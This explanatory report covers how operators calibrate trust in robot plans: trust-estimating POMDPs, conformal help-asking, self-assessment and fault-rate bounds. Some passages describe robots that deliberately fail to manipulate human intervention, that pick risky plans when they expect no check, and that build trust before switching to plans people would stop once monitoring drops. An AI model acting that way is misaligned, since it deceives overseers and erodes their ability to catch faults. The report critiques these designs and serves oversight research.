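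Having to supervise may at least keep people more alert. In Tang, Lu and You (2026), *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, 30 men used a driving simulator manually, with partial automation they had to monitor, and with full automation they didn't have to monitor. They detected hazards better with partial automation. Detecting hazards is different from judging how reliable the car is, so this result only indirectly supports the idea that checking improves calibration.

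### Robots that estimate their user's trust

Some researchers have tried to have the robot's software manage trust. The table-clearing robot uses a trust-POMDP, a version of a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The software can observe which objects are on the table but not the person's trust, which it represents as a number from 1 to 7.

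The model has two parts, which Chen and colleagues fitted to the ratings and choices of the 222 people who did the task online. One predicts how trust changes:

new trust = α · old trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person took over, and on which object was involved. The other part predicts what the person will do. If b is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, which rises with trust, then

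chance of letting the robot continue = S(b · r₁ + (1 − b) · r₂)

where r₁ is the reward if the robot succeeds and r₂ the reward if it fails. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of moving the glass safely. The expected reward is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and the formula gives a 14% chance that the person will let the robot continue. If they think it has a 90% chance of success, the expected reward rises to 1.8 and the chance that they let it continue rises to 86%.

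The software infers a person's trust from what the person does. If it starts by treating these two levels of confidence as equally likely and the person grabs the glass, the probability that they have the higher level falls from 50% to 14%. By the same formula, grabbing a bottle would lower the probability only to about 45%, because people at both levels let the robot take bottles.

The software then chooses the order of objects with the highest expected total reward, accounting for how each outcome will change the person's trust and later choices. The robot therefore started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and chose the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. They tested 201 people online, using videos, and 20 in person, using a real robot arm.

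The trust-POMDP teams earned significantly higher scores in both experiments. Online, people took over 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In person, they never took over for the can and took over 71% less often for the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit came from the robot attempting risky objects once trust had built up.

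The robot may not have needed to model trust to achieve this. A simple rule to start with the easy objects would have produced much the same order, but the experiments didn't test such a rule. The model that included trust also predicted people's choices only slightly better than a model without it, even though it had more values to adjust.

A successor, *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), applies the idea to a supervisor who can take over from a robot. Its method updates an estimate of the supervisor's trust based on the incidents the robot meets, how well the robot handles them and whether the supervisor intervenes. Software like this could treat a surgeon's takeover as a sign of distrust when the actual reason was a hospital rule or an unusually frail patient. It might then try to rebuild trust that the surgeon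 had not lost.

### Raising trust without deserving it

In these experiments the robot never failed, so people's trust became more accurate as it rose. The same method could mislead people about a worse robot. If a robot can move bottles but usually drops glasses, three successes with bottles will make people more willing to let it take the glass, even though they have learned almost nothing about how it handles glasses. The trust-POMDP uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate values for different functions might be more accurate.

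How a robot behaves depends largely on what its designers tell it to maximise. Chen and colleagues calculated what the robot would do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose, with the reward for each bottle reduced to 0.3. A robot designed to maximise the team's score would try the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it would deliberately fail with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. A robot designed to maximise trust would start with the glass, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to take over before they see it fail.

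The robot that maximised the score averaged −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, while the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65 over the same number. The difference shows that more trust isn't always better. But the simulations don't show whether real people would respond to deliberate failures as the model predicts.

Both scores are well below what a simple warning could achieve. If the robot told the person that it usually drops glasses, and the person believed it, the person would take the glass and leave the rest to the robot. The team would score 2 for the can and 0.9 for the three bottles, a total of 2.9. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure partly because their arm couldn't speak, but a robot that shows its plan on a screen for approval could display the warning there too.

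Deliberate failures also work only while people don't know they are deliberate. In the model, people don't expect the robot to deceive them and judge it mainly by its apparent ability. Once operators learn that the robot sometimes drops bottles on purpose, they can no longer take a dropped bottle as a sign of clumsiness, and they would have reason to doubt its successes and warnings too.

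## Deciding which plans can go unchecked

An operator who checks every plan learns a lot about the robot but saves little time. The operator could instead check only the plans to which the robot's software gives a low confidence score, stop checking after a long run of sound plans, or check some plans at random. Each of these methods lets some faulty plans through, so the operator needs to know roughly how many.

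### Asking when the software is unsure

Language models can attach a probability to each action they propose, but they often give high probabilities to wrong actions. A rule such as "ask if the best option is below 80%" therefore has no known error rate. The KnowNo system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) solves this with conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using past cases whose correct answers are known.

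KnowNo's language model proposes four next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. For calibration, the researchers used 400 example situations, labelled the correct option in each, and recorded the probability the model had given it. With N past cases and a chosen error rate ε, the basic method sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes as its threshold the one at position

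(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Suppose there are 19 past cases and the operator accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-highest probability the model gave to a correct action, which is the second-lowest of the 19. If the two lowest were 0.08 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22.

Now the robot has to put a bracket in one of two fixtures. The table shows the model's probabilities for four candidate actions, first with a vague instruction and then with a clear one. It leaves out the "not listed" option for simplicity.

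| Candidate action | "Put it in the fixture" | "Put it in the left fixture" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bracket in the left fixture | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Put the bracket in the right fixture | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Return the bracket to the tray | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hold the bracket up to the camera | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With the vague instruction, two actions pass the threshold, so the robot asks the operator to choose between them. With the clear instruction, only one action passes, and the robot carries it out. If the operator wanted an error rate of 5%, the threshold would drop to 0.08. Two actions would then pass even with the clear instruction, so the robot would ask in both cases.

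The guarantee comes from ranking the new case with the 19 old ones by the probability the model gives each correct action. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. Its correct action falls below the threshold only if it lands in one of the two lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. The correct action therefore passes in at least 90% of cases, even if the model's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, KnowNo still reached its target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

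### What the guarantee leaves out

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62% of trials. With KnowNo, it chose correctly in 87% but completed the task in only 76%, presumably because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct choice. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses and has correctly identified the objects around it.

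The guarantee also covers all cases together, while the operator relies on it for the unchecked ones. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials and ended up with a wrong choice in 13% of all trials. If every wrong choice came from a trial without a question, 39% of its unchecked choices were wrong. The real figure is probably lower, but an overall success rate of 87% doesn't rule out 39%.

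New cases also have to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold set with brackets and two fixtures can't be relied on for a third fixture or a technician who gives instructions differently. And the operator has to answer correctly. When the correct action isn't among the options shown, the operator is supposed to stop the robot, but people who tend to accept a machine's suggestions may pick one of the options instead.

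Later systems address some of these problems. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold and the robot has to ask less often. *CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction in a navigating robot to decide when the language model should reason at length instead of answering quickly, so an unclear case takes more computing time rather than a person's attention.

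In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every action it chooses. Their software samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulation, and has an AI model describe each result in words. It then applies a conformal threshold to the descriptions and to a "none of the above" option. If only one description passes, the robot makes that movement. If more than one option passes, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, then learns from the correction.

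With Yuan and colleagues' method, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's time steps in a task of placing a cup in one of two bins. The figure was 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question to the user as one time step, no matter how long the user took to answer, which favours their method. Their guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions. If the simulation shows a peg going into a hole that it would really miss, the software may confidently choose that movement.

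### Checking whether the robot's assumptions still hold

A slipped camera can make a wrong action look like the obvious choice, so the robot won't ask for help. Cao, Gautam and colleagues deal with this in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* by monitoring the assumptions behind the robot's software. Designers list these assumptions, such as that the camera image is current, that the robot moves straight when commanded to, and that nothing else in the room is moving. They write a small program to check each one, and others to track measures of progress, such as the robot's average speed.

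The software then looks for past runs with similar readings and calculates

predicted total time = time so far + planned time left × η

where η is how many times longer than planned the rest of a similar run took. Suppose a robot has worked for 60 seconds, plans to need another 100, and has a limit of 220. If η is 1.5, the prediction is 210 seconds and the robot should finish in time. If η is 1.8, the prediction is 240 seconds and it should not. The software makes this prediction from several past runs, gives more weight to the most similar ones, and reports the weighted share that would finish in time as the chance of success. An operator could step in when that chance falls below a chosen level.

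Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots and a real arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks. When they suddenly degraded a simulated robot's camera, the programs that checked assumptions lowered the predicted chance of success almost at once. Predictions based only on progress took much longer to fall, because the robot had been doing well until then.

The method failed when the researchers damaged a simulated robot's motors more severely than in any past run. The software detected that its assumptions no longer held, but kept predicting success for a long time. In another test, a person moved each block away as the real arm reached for it. The program meant to detect movement in the scene wasn't working properly, so the assumption checks kept predicting success, but the progress measures revealed the problem within about 40 seconds. For one simulated robot, the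 self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that performed the task.

A simpler method uses the robot's own success rates. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that records how often each of its actions succeeds and multiplies the rates to estimate the chance that a whole plan will work. A plan of ten actions that each succeed 98% of the time has an 82% chance of working, so a long plan may be worth checking even when every step is reliable. If a normally reliable gripper fails to close, the software compares recent results with its records of earlier faults and may infer that the gripper is jammed. It can then lower its estimate for other plans that need the gripper before the robot tries them.

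Multiplying the rates assumes that steps fail independently, which Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. The success rates also measure only whether the robot achieved the goal its software set, so picking up the wrong bracket counts as a success if the software chose that bracket.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule that engineers can use for simulations also applies to plans that a person has checked. If a fraction p of plans is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that n plans in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 plans and a fault rate of 1%, this is about 5%, so if a person finds no faults in 300 plans, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%.

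This assumes that the checker catches every fault. If the checker catches only a share d, the chance that a plan is faulty and the checker notices is p·d, so the bound becomes

3 / (d·n)

With 300 clean checks and a detection rate of 60%, the bound is 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%. The operator would need 500 clean checks to bring it down to 1%.

| Clean checks | Bound if the checker catches all faults | 60% of faults | 20% of faults |
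|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.5% |

If the checker can't detect a kind of fault, d is zero for that fault, and no number of clean checks gives a useful bound on how often it occurs. In the radiotherapy experiment, none of the physicists noticed a plan based on the wrong CT scan, so a thousand approvals from them would provide almost no evidence about how often that error occurs.

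The more a faulty plan would cost, the lower the bound has to be. With the costs and detection rate from the earlier cost example, if a faulty plan costs $5,000, a check costs more than it saves once the fault rate is below about 1.5%. If a faulty plan costs $50,000, the threshold is about 0.15%. Showing that the fault rate is below the threshold takes about 330 checks that find no fault in the first case and 3,300 in the second. A surgeon who performs 200 robotic operations a year, with one plan for each, would need more than 16 years to reach 3,300.

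A single fault also increases the number of checks needed. With one fault in n checks, the upper bound on the fault rate for a perfect checker rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs about 470 checks to get it below 1%. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the operator may have to restart the count.

### When the count has to start again

The bound applies to future plans only if they are as likely to be faulty as the ones in the record. New software can change that likelihood, because an update that fixes one fault may introduce another. A new site may have different lighting, equipment or data entry habits. A new kind of task may depend on parts of the software that the old one hardly used.

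Pooling old and new plans can hide a difference in their fault rates. Suppose a robot has 1,000 clean checks on metal brackets and 50 on glass panels. With a perfect checker, the upper bound on the fault rate is just under 0.3% for both combined, but 6% for glass panels alone. If the robot handled only a few panels among many brackets, it could damage one panel in 25 and still have a very low overall fault rate.

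The methods based on confidence and self-assessment also have to be updated when the robot or its conditions change. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their threshold after the robot learns from corrections, because the old threshold was based on how the robot moved before. Cao and colleagues' simulation of a damaged robot shows what can happen when past runs no longer resemble the current one.

After an update, engineers can still use part of the old record if they run the new software on stored inputs. If it produces exactly the same plans as before for 300 old cases, the earlier checks still apply to those plans. If some plans differ, a person can check just those. This saves a lot of work after a small update, but it doesn't help with a new site or task, because the stored inputs come from the old one.

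### Checking at random

Once the operator stops checking plans, the record stops growing, and the robot could get worse without anyone noticing. Random checks keep adding to the record. They can also affect which plans a robot chooses, if its software takes the chance of a check into account.

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, analyse that situation as a game between a robot and its supervisor. They define trust as the supervisor's choice not to observe the robot's plan or its execution, although many researchers would call that reliance. The robot has to bring an employee coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips, or carry both on one tray and risk spilling coffee on the parcel. The robot isn't malicious, but its software tries to use few resources, perhaps because a company rents it out or it has other people to serve.

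The robot's costs in their example include planning, travel and a penalty of 20 if the supervisor rejects the plan.

| Robot's plan | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| One tray (risky) | 23.54 | 13.54 |
| Two trips (safe) | 17.80 | 17.80 |

If the supervisor checks with probability q, the risky plan costs the robot an average of

23.54·q + 13.54·(1 − q) = 13.54 + 10·q

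The safe plan always has a cost of 17.80. The robot will choose it if 13.54 + 10·q is greater than 17.80, so q must be above 0.426. The supervisor therefore has to check more than 42.6% of plans, at times the robot can't predict.

The supervisor could watch the robot work instead of checking its plan. The robot loses more if it is stopped partway, 26.54 in total, so watching about 33% of the time is enough. But in the example, watching a safe delivery takes the supervisor 8 units of effort, while checking its plan takes only 0.95. Even though the supervisor has to check plans more often, checking takes much less effort on average, about 0.4 units per delivery compared with 2.6 for watching.

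The 42.6% figure depends on the supervisor noticing every risky plan they check. If they notice only 60%, they have to check at least 71% of plans to have the same effect. If they notice fewer than 42.6%, even checking every plan won't make the safe plan the better choice for the robot.

It also depends on the robot expecting its supervisor to reject the risky plan. In the example, half of all supervisors think one tray is fine, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has. The risky plan then has an average cost of 13.54 + 5·q, so a strict supervisor would have to check more than 85% of plans. Sengupta and colleagues calculate their threshold using only the strict supervisor's costs, which makes random checking look more efficient than it would be with an uncertain robot.

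A higher penalty would reduce the need for checks. If the penalty for rejection were 40 instead of 20, a supervisor whom the robot knew to be strict would need to check only about 14% of plans. Designers who can change the penalty might simply forbid the risky plan, but *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior*, a later version of the work by Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, argues that this may not be enough. The robot may also have to obey constraints from third parties, so telling it the supervisor's rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

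Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an imaginary hour between monitoring such a robot and grading exam papers for money. The best choice was to monitor for just under 20 minutes. On the first of five attempts, only five students came close. Eighteen monitored more than they needed to, and nine monitored too little, so the robot took the risky plan. Most got closer to 20 minutes with practice. In a real workplace, that practice would mean letting the robot carry out some risky plans, and a sensible supervisor would stay well above the threshold because its value is uncertain.

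Many robots, probably including STAR, compute the same plan whether or not anyone will check it, so random checks don't change how they behave. The checks do measure how well a robot plans, but they offer little protection against any particular fault. If an operator checks 10% of plans and catches 60% of the faulty ones among them, 94% of all faulty plans go ahead. If an update then raised the fault rate to 5%, the operator would catch the first faulty plan after about 330 plans on average, about 17 of them faulty.

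### Robots that adapt to being trusted

Whereas the supervisor's checks influence the robot in the monitoring game, the robot in Zahedi and colleagues' *Trust-Aware Planning* chooses plans partly for their effect on how much people monitor it. Like the table-clearing robot, it tracks a person's trust. While trust is low, it chooses the plan the person expects, even if that plan is less efficient. Once trust is high, it switches to the most efficient plan, which the person might stop if they saw it.

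The researchers tested this with 79 people over ten rounds. In each round, participants could monitor a simulated robot or earn 100 points by labelling images. They earned another 100 points if the robot succeeded and lost 200 if it failed. If they were monitoring and stopped the robot, they got 50. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best route usually looked impossible to them.

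Each level of trust had its own task. The monitoring rates come from participants whose robots did not adapt to their trust.

| Trust level | Chance of monitoring | Robot's cost, expected plan | Robot's cost, cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 64% | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 52% | 17 | 8 |
| Highest | 23% | 500 | 19 |

The robot that adapted to trust ended with an average trust rating of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two plans at random and 0.39 for one that always chose the lowest-cost plan. A robot that always followed the expected plan built trust at least as well, but its total cost, including the time people spent monitoring, averaged 3,170, while the adaptive robot's averaged 156. Nearly all of this saving came from the task at the highest trust level. The other three tasks could have reduced the robot's cost by at most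 90 units over ten rounds.

The researchers excluded people who monitored the robot in three or fewer rounds, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. The results therefore leave out the people who were most willing to let it work unchecked.

Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's map is correct, so a surprising plan is a better one. If the map is wrong, their strategy becomes dangerous, because the robot builds trust with plans that people would approve anyway, then uses its most surprising plans when people are least likely to check. At the highest trust level, about 77% of those plans would go unmonitored. They acknowledge this risk and suggest that a robot unsure of its own model could include a large penalty for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't encourage complete trust. However, a robot that is confident in a wrong model would give that penalty little weight.

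### Combining the methods

An operator can use several of these methods with the same robot, but has to keep a separate record for each. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans a month and asks for help with 200 of them. The operator checks those 200, along with a random 10% of the other 800. The plans the robot asked about are probably harder than the rest, so they are a poor guide to the plans that would go unchecked, and the operator should judge those by the 80 random checks alone.

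If the checker catches 60% of faults, the operator needs 500 random checks that find no fault to bring the bound down to 1%. At 80 checks a month, that takes more than six months. If the manufacturer updates the software every three months and the count restarts each time, the operator never gets beyond 240 checks, and the bound never falls below about 2%. Randomly checking 21% of the 800 plans each month would bring it down to 1% just before each update.
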